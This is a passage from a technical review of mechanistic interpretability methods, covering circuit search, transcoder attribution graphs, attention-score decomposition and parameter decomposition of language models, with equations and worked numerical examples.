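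Finding the circuits also took 256 runs of mask training for each model and task to tune the settings. The researchers fitted a rescaling of the circuits' final logits, which they admit may not be principled. For the three circuits they studied closely, they removed leftover units by hand, spending about a day on each circuit. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the surviving weights can be understood individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

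These results explain the sparse model, but nobody has shown that a dense model does the same tasks in the same way. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their internal values. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training a paired sparse model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

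### Learning how to search

ACDC and Edge Pruning run a new search for every task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single policy that could prune GPT-2 small for many tasks. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that score highest under EAP-IG. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the edges out of one unit, or stop. It earns a reward for cutting edges and a much larger penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge cut.

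Khadka trained the policy on 12 tasks, tested it on seven new ones, and compared it with ACDC and with greedy selection from EAP-IG scores. The table covers six of the ten tasks compared. It shows the smallest circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 and marks the exceptions.

| Task | ACDC: edges (model runs) | Greedy selection: edges | Policy: edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 |
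| Year completion | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 |
| "He" or "she" | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 (6,590) | 700 | 440 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | 113 (5,171), faithfulness only 0.72 | 3,000 | 650, faithfulness 0.89 |

ACDC found the smallest sufficiently faithful circuit on nine of the ten tasks. Greedy selection did nearly as well when the behaviour depended on a few edges, but very badly when it depended on many. The policy performed between the two on most tasks and took about 2,500 model runs each time.

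That figure excludes training, which took about 600,000 runs. ACDC averaged about 8,300 runs per task, so the policy would have to handle around 100 new tasks before it saved any runs overall. This estimate assumes no extra training on the new tasks, but the policy's results in the last three rows and for "he" or "she" came after about 40,000 further training runs per task. Khadka does not claim a saving and presents the work as evidence that a search procedure can transfer between tasks.

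The policy is more useful for checking how well top-k selection works. Before any extra training, its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges on nine of ten tasks. Top-k selection would have left out 30% to 50% of the edges the policy kept, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks. So gradient scores can narrow the search to a few thousand candidate edges, but they are a poor guide to which of those to keep.

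### Limits on finding the smallest circuit

Trying every possible circuit is infeasible, since the edges of GPT-2 small have 2^32,491 subsets, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. A more efficient algorithm might avoid most of that work. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether one can exist in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

One of their problems is to find, for a given MLP, input x and number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as the whole network, if such a circuit exists. They prove that this is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. They also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, so accepting a circuit close to the smallest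 size doesn't remove the difficulty either. Some versions that require the circuit to match the network on every possible input are harder still.

These results rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest faithful circuit. They are worst-case results, so trained language models may not be among the hard cases. They also concern exact agreement in MLPs, while researchers usually accept a small average error in transformers. ACDC and Edge Pruning regularly find small, faithful circuits, but these may not be the smallest. The size of a published circuit is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest possible size, and the factor-of-two gap between ACDC and Edge Pruning shows how loose that limit can be.

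Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it, though other units may be unnecessary. If units are removed one at a time, in any order, some single removal must break the behaviour, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Repeatedly halving the range of candidates finds such a removal in about 15 tests for 32,491 parts. The units left just before that removal form the circuit, which could still be almost as large as the network, and a different order could give a different circuit. Other work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), attaches formal guarantees to the circuits it finds, but a guarantee that a circuit works does not show that it is the smallest.

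## Tracing one prompt through learned features

After finding a small circuit of heads, neurons or edges, researchers still have to work out what each part does. Learned features can make this easier because many respond to something a person can name, such as a plural noun or the word "digital".

### Feature circuits for whole tasks

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from features for whole tasks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. These rewrite each internal value x as

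x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, between 1% and 15% of the variance. The two sides are exactly equal, so features and errors can both serve as units of the original model. Marks and colleagues scored them with integrated gradients and kept those above a threshold.

On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these units accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours features because each error is a whole vector, which can carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail contained 86 features and errors, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

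Feature circuits were still useful for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. They then ablated the features that a person judged to be related to gender. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

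A sparse autoencoder describes what a value contains but not how an MLP layer computed it. Connecting a feature before the layer to one after it requires a gradient through thousands of neurons, and that gradient changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the layer's output from its input through a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach to build attribution graphs.

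### Training the substitute

Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the estimated MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of the true MLP output y^ℓ. The encoder matrix W_enc determines what activates each feature, and the decoder matrices W_dec determine what that feature adds to each layer. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

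Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and y^ℓ, summed over layers, plus a penalty for each active feature. The penalty uses tanh, which levels off, so it barely increases when a strongly active feature becomes stronger. This encourages a few strong features instead of many weak ones.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on broad data for two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The researchers estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter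 version would take about 3,800 hours.

Connections across layers make the graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer, and separate transcoders for each layer show every repetition as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph hides. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism.

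### From a rough copy to an exact one

Replacing every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's estimate gives a *replacement model*. The best one for the 18-layer model had the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a copy whose top token is different half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Errors can also compound, because those in early layers change the inputs to later ones.

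To explain one prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation divisors and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the estimate as a constant. These constants are the error nodes.
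3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

Suppose an MLP layer's true output at one token is (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder's estimate is (2.6, 1.3). The error node adds (0.4, −0.3), which restores the true output. With this correction at every layer and token, the local replacement model has the same internal values and logits as the original on this prompt.

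This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would produce it even if the features were useless. It also holds only for this one prompt, since a different prompt has different errors and attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

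### Why the edges add up exactly

Once the attention patterns and divisors are constants, a signal travelling from one feature to another passes only through multiplications by fixed numbers and additions. The edge from source feature s to target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t.

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J^ℓ describes how the fixed attention heads and the residual stream carry the signal from the source's position to the target's. The sum covers each layer from the source's up to the one before the target's.

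Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the decoder vector (1, 0.5) for a single layer. One head copies the source's output to the target's position with an attention weight of 0.8, and the target's encoder vector is (0.5, 1). Then w = 0.8 × (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8, and the edge is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the target also receives 0.9 from another feature, 0.3 from an input token and −0.4 from an error node, its total input is the sum of the four edges, 2.4.

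Attribution patching only estimates such effects, while these edges give the exact effect on the target's input before the threshold is applied. Removing a source can still change the target's activation by more than the value of the source's edge. For example, if the target's input is 2.4 and its threshold is 1, its activation is 2.4. Removing a source with an edge of 1.6 lowers the input to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 2.4, to 0.

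One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces edges only for the 7,500 most influential features so that the graphs fit in memory.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other node along all paths is

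B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. Suppose feature X supplies 40% of the scaled input to feature Y. Feature Y supplies 50% of the input to the output token, and X supplies 10% of that input directly. The influence of X on the output is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3.

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", it keeps 55 nodes. A node threshold of 95% would keep 236, and 70% would keep 27. Ameisen and colleagues chose the defaults by hand to balance detail against readability. Because the calculation ignores signs, two inputs that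 cancel each other out can both rank highly.

The transcoder's training also affects how many nodes remain in the graph. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues found that the best small graphs came from transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wanted to keep after pruning.

### How the model writes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues' main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Apart from a marker for capital letters, the answer is a single token, so the model has to put all three letters together before it outputs any of them.

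The pruned graph is still too large to understand at a glance, so the researchers group related features by hand into *supernodes*. For example, they group three features that are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. All three promote the same later features, and only the word's first letter, D, matters on this prompt.

The main path begins with features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry their signals to the end of the prompt, where other features promote each word's first letter in the right place. The researchers label two of these groups "say D_" and "say _A". The signals for D and A combine in "say DA_" features, and the letter features together activate a "say DAG" feature, which raises the answer's logit. The word features also raise this logit directly through attention heads. Features for being in an acronym and for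 an N at the start of an acronym raise it too.

"National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so whether it also describes the original model needs testing. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activations of all the features in a supernode by −1 and measuring the effects later in the original model. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at this strength barely affected the answer, perhaps partly because that group has only one feature while "say D_" has six. Multiplying by −5 did affect it.

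These tests are weaker than they may seem. With attention held fixed, changing the source changes the target's input by simple arithmetic, so the first link in a chain is almost certain to pass and only the later links test the explanation. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the strongest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. They suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism.

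Addition gives a more demanding test, because a proposed mechanism can predict a specific wrong answer. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph seems right about the separate paths but does not reliably predict what happens when one is disturbed.

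They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72. Influence scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than direct edges did.

Long chains are less reliable than short ones. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences compounded over later layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. The tests also held attention fixed in the original model, so they could not detect errors caused by assuming that attention stays fixed.

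### Explaining where the model attends

For some prompts, fixed attention makes the graph almost useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that features on the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. When the model picks option B, 1945, for the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model chose B over A and C.

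Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Before softmax, a head's score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where x_q is the residual stream at the position doing the attending, x_k is the residual stream at the position it may attend to, and W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. If each residual stream is a sum of features, multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

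aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ), for feature i at the first position and feature j at the second.

If feature i has an activation of 2, feature j has an activation of 3, and the part in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms come from constants and reconstruction errors.

In the Sally example, the important heads gave high scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the chosen heads used them to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads, but less than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

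For the question about the war, the heads attended to the option whose tokens had active "correct answer" features. Strengthening these features on a wrong option while suppressing them on the right one shifted the model's choice. How the model identified 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes obscured the signals arriving from other words.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Unexpectedly, some heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question was plausible and others when it wasn't, and each group activated different features. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question.

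To find the heads behind an edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. A transcoder edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. With sparse autoencoders, each edge crosses only one layer, so they can calculate each head's share. But they lose the exact edges through MLP layers that transcoders provide. Their method also explains each attention score separately, while softmax makes attention depend on how all the scores compare.

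Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of feature pairs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning* trains separate transcoders for queries and keys, then learns a mask that keeps only the pairs needed to reproduce the attention pattern. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few interpretable directions that queries and keys share.

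A more complete solution would replace the attention layers with sparse parts too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this in a two-layer model and recovered the circuit for repeating a sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool that applies this approach to Qwen3-1.7B. The tool's graphs have separate nodes for attention and list the feature pairs behind each one.

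Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 further training that removed most of its attention connections. Across ten graphs, covering 90% of the attribution required an average of 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. As with weight-sparse models, the graphs explain the modified model rather than the original.

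### Features that are switched off

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about a well-known person. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know what switched off the "can't answer" features, but the graph leaves those features out because they are inactive.

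A feature's input is a sum of edges whether or not that input exceeds the threshold, so a researcher can add a particular inactive feature to the graph. Choosing one from tens of millions is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and studied the features active on either set. This requires a well-chosen contrast prompt, which a single-prompt method was supposed to make unnecessary.

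### Making graphs easier to produce and label

Once one group has trained a transcoder, others can reuse it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that initially supported two small models from Google and Meta. The website Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without writing code, and Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made there. They report that several groups reproduced many of the original findings, though with gaps and some parts that could not be interpreted.

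Using neurons as the nodes avoids training a transcoder. Arora and colleagues did this for their question about Dallas and its state capital, but sorted the neurons by hand. The later ADAG pipeline by Arora and colleagues automates the sorting. For each neuron on each prompt, it lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It then groups neurons with similar lists.

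The similarity score for two neurons combines the similarity of their input lists and the similarity of their output lists by taking the harmonic mean, with negative values counted as zero. If the input lists have a similarity of 0.9 and the output lists 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45. If the output lists point in opposite directions, the score is zero even when the input lists match perfectly. This prevents ADAG from grouping a neuron that promotes "Austin" with one that suppresses it. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. But the groups were not clearly separate. They scored 0.07 on a separation scale from −1 to 1, or 0.19 with 64 groups. A person also still has to choose the number of groups.

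One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another uses them to predict the numbers in the two lists. On eight groups from the capitals task, predictions from AI-written descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input lists, about the same as for human-written ones (0.78). For the output lists, the AI-written descriptions did better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. Part of this lead may exist because ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. Arora and colleagues also used the pipeline to find groups responsible for harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

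Automatic labels could also correct a bias in how people label features, since researchers usually look at the words around where a feature is active. Arora and colleagues found that the previous eight tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the explanation lay further back in the text.

### From one prompt to a domain

An attribution graph can show how a model computes 36 + 59 without showing how the model adds in general. Lindsey and colleagues describe these graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. To find a more general mechanism, a researcher has to compare many graphs or look at connections that don't depend on the prompt.

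Transcoders do have such connections. When a signal stays at one token position and travels only through the residual stream, the weight between two features is the dot product of the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues call this a *virtual weight*. Most virtual weights are hard to interpret on their own, because two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

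Restricting the inputs makes the weights easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, promote features for a sum that ends in 5.

The model may not, however, represent addition as the large table of separate cases that the transcoder graphs show. Lindsey and colleagues cite other research suggesting that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry-like operations. Training rewards transcoders for producing accurate outputs from few active features, but does not require them to preserve the geometry of the model's own representation.

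## Decomposing only the weights that the chosen inputs use

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, so it may reach the right output by steps that the layer doesn't take. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into pieces that add up to the originals, so any selection of pieces is a possible setting of the same network's weights. It also treats attention and MLP layers the same way. Researchers first developed it for whole networks, and the version for chosen inputs keeps most of the rules.

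### Finding pieces that a model can do without

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, started from the idea that a network doesn't need everything it has learned on every input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, removing that fact should change its answer to a question about the sky but not to one about tax law. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for pieces of the weights that behave like this. The pieces must sum to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should involve few layers and few directions.

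For each input, APD scores the pieces with gradients, keeps the k highest-scoring pieces and trains them to reproduce the network's output. This recovered the known mechanisms of several small artificial networks. But every piece is as large as the whole network, so 1,000 pieces take 1,000 times the memory. The researcher also has to guess k in advance, and gradient scores are often inaccurate.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large pieces with *subcomponents*. A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors, so storing it takes only those two vectors. Multiplying it by an input x gives U scaled by the dot product V · x, so the subcomponent responds only to the part of x along V, and its output always lies along U. A weight matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in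 superposition.

The stochastic method (SPD) also replaces the gradient scores. A small extra network learns the *causal importance* g of each subcomponent on each input, a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. Training checks these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask

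m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

With g = 0.2, for example, the mask can take any value from 0.2 to 1. One loss penalises any change in the model's output under these masks. Another penalises the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive number, so a subcomponent gets a high importance only if removing it would change the output.

SPD succeeded on an artificial network where APD had failed. The network compresses five features into two numbers, passes them through an identity matrix (which changes nothing) and expands them again. SPD found one subcomponent for each feature and two for the identity matrix, which is the fewest rank-one matrices that can add up to it.

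### Removing the worst combination

The output should be preserved when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed, not only when all of them are. Bushnaq and colleagues show why with a counterexample in their 2026 work on the four-layer language model. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example, built to give the right output on that example, and mark all the other pieces as unimportant there. Removing all the unimportant pieces would then leave a perfect reconstruction, but the pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Removing only some of them would reveal the problem, because those that remained would disturb the output.

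Random masks rarely produce the most harmful combination. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents judged unimportant each change a logit by 0.1, half raising it and half lowering it. Under random masks, these changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.9. Removing only the 500 that lower the logit gives an error of 50.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore also searches for harmful masks. It adjusts the masks by gradient ascent, within the range that the causal importances allow, to increase the KL divergence from the original model's output. It then trains the subcomponents to keep that divergence low under those masks. VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are active very often, to split up those that combine unrelated mechanisms. Each matrix also gets a *Delta component*, the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents, which another penalty keeps small. Bushnaq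 and colleagues compare VPD to singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, except that VPD chooses the pieces by their effects on the model's output.

The four-layer model has 24 weight matrices apart from its embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were used. On average, 205 were important at each token position. Many attention subcomponents span several heads. For example, one pair makes the model attend to the tokens just before the current one in most of its layer's heads. A circuit made of whole heads would have to represent this as several mechanisms.

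The reconstruction is still rough. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss on ordinary text rose from 2.71 to about 3, which the original model had reached 8% to 12% of the way through its training. The decomposition also fails under more intensive searches for harmful masks.

After decomposing the whole model, a researcher can still narrow the explanation to one prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new causal importances that only had to preserve this prediction. When they trained without adversarial masks, six subcomponents were enough, and using only those six raised the probability to 0.895. One path carried femaleness from "princess", and another promoted pronouns after "lost". But the probability fell below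 0.0005 when an adversarial search could partly restore the other subcomponents. When they included adversarial masks in training, the graph needed 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues expect much of the earlier work with learned masks to have the same problem, because it never tested partial ablations.

### What isolated prompts leave open

This way of narrowing the explanation requires a full decomposition first. Decomposing the model on just the prompts of interest would take far less computation, and Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried this with SPD. They took two sentences that GPT-2 small completes correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods".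 Suppressing the corresponding directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the right sport for that athlete, with little effect on unrelated examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit did not remove the link from sport to athlete.

Christensen and Smith warn that decomposing the weights on so few inputs leaves many subcomponents unused, and that training can build new computation into them instead of recovering the model's own. They tried to prevent this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so that the replacements had to work with the original layers.

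A more basic difficulty appears even with a 2 × 2 matrix. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), so that it doubles the first input and triples the second. Suppose the only target input is e₁ = (1, 0), for which the right output is (2, 0). Consider a subcomponent with

U = (2, 0) and V = (1, c).

On e₁, V · x is 1, so the output is (2, 0) whatever c is, and the target data give no reason to prefer c = 0 to c = 5. On another input, e₂ = (0, 1), V · x is c, so the subcomponent outputs (2c, 0). The rest of the matrix, W − UVᵀ, has rows (0, −2c) and (0, 3), so it outputs (−2c, 3), and the two add up to the correct output, (0, 3). Removing the subcomponent leaves (−2c, 3), which is correct only if c = 0. With c = 5, removing it to change only the output on e₁ would also change the output on e₂ from (0, 3) to (−10, 3).

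Requiring the subcomponents to sum to W, as SPD does, doesn't determine c. The rest of W is itself a rank-one piece, with U = (−2c, 3) and V = (0, 1). It outputs zero on the target input e₁, so both pieces pass every ablation test there for any c.

The edits to the two athletes may have had so few side effects because Christensen and Smith didn't subtract the learned subcomponents. They removed only as much as the original matrix contains along the same pair of directions. In the example with c = 5, this would change the first output on e₂ by only about −0.38 and remove only 4% of the effect on e₁. Their edits did lower the probability of the right sport, so the directions they found were probably not that far off, but the method didn't guarantee this. Vigouroux and Sharkey did find side effects after decomposing two isolated prompts.

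### Two streams of data and a catch-all

Bushnaq and colleagues suggested decomposing a model on a subset of its data as future work, to save computation. Targeted parameter decomposition, the method that Vigouroux and Sharkey developed, does this but also uses ordinary text to settle what the target inputs leave open. It replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ · (W − U₁V₁ᵀ − U₂V₂ᵀ − …).

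The part in brackets is the Delta component. If every mask is 1, the subcomponents cancel and W′ equals W. VPD keeps the Delta component small, but here it may be large and of any rank, because it holds all the mechanisms that the target inputs don't use. The mask mᵢ can take any value from μᵢ, the causal importance of subcomponent i, up to 1.

Each training step uses one batch of target inputs and an equally large batch from the model's original training data. The two batches have different rules:

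| | Target inputs | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Delta component | Reduced by any amount, to do the most damage | Always fully on |
| Subcomponent masks | Random in one loss, chosen to do the most damage in another | Random |
| Penalty on causal importance | Yes | Yes, with twice the weight |

The total loss for a step is

KL_random + β · KL_worst + λ Σ μᵢᵖ on the target batch, plus KL_random + 2λ Σ μᵢᵖ on the ordinary batch,

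where each KL term is the divergence from the original model's output and β and λ are weights that the researcher sets. The penalty counts double on ordinary text because fewer subcomponents are active there.

Each rule serves a purpose in the 2 × 2 example. Suppose that U is (1, 0) instead of (2, 0), so the subcomponent supplies only half of the correct output on e₁ and the Delta component supplies the rest. Setting m_Δ to 0 then gives the output (1, 0) instead of the correct (2, 0). Ablating the Delta component on target inputs therefore forces the subcomponents to produce the whole output on those inputs.

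If U = (2, 0) again but e₂ is treated as ordinary text, the first output with the Delta component on is 2cm − 2c, or −2c(1 − m), when it should be 0. Training can remove this error by setting c to 0, or by giving the subcomponent a causal importance of 1 on e₂, so that m never drops below 1. The penalty adds to the loss of the second solution, so the loss is lowest when c = 0 and the importance is 0. Without a penalty on ordinary text, c could stay at 5.

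The penalty on ordinary text also moves unrelated mechanisms into the Delta component. A subcomponent that handled only e₂ would add to the loss whenever e₂ appeared, while the Delta component can do the same job without a penalty. But a mechanism that both kinds of input use has to stay among the subcomponents, because the network can't rely on the Delta component for target inputs.

In the decomposition for CSS code, Vigouroux and Sharkey lowered the exponent p from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a causal importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.01, so many subcomponents can remain slightly active while training determines which ones matter. At p = 0.4, the penalty is about 0.4, which pushes small values to zero. They also added a loss computed with the Delta component switched off and every subcomponent switched on, so that unused subcomponents don't disturb the output.

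### Toy models and consistency checks

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested the method on artificial networks with known mechanisms. One has 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, and it calculates x + ReLU(x) for each input x, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A full decomposition finds 100 subcomponents in the first matrix, one per input. When they targeted three inputs, the method found the three correct subcomponents, which stayed inactive on the other 97 inputs. It converged in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition, and it worked when allowed as few as five subcomponents per matrix instead of at least 100.

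They also returned to the network with five features and an identity matrix. Decomposing it on one feature alone, without ordinary data, gave the right weights for that feature and arbitrary weights for the other four, as in the 2 × 2 example. The targeted method found one subcomponent in each matrix, with the correct weights. In the identity matrix, it found only the slice that this feature passes through, but it recovered the whole identity matrix when the target included three features.

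Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so Vigouroux and Sharkey instead checked whether two decompositions of one agreed. They decomposed the four-layer model on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" twice, from different random starting points, and matched the subcomponents across the two runs. Matched subcomponents read very similar directions. The directions they wrote were somewhat less similar in the query and key matrices of attention layers, which can change together without changing where the model attends. By comparison, when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the full decomposition, the average similarity of matched directions was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

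Next, they decomposed the model on each prompt separately. Decomposing it on both prompts together should give roughly the subcomponents found for either prompt alone. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match: 18 only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one and 32 in both.

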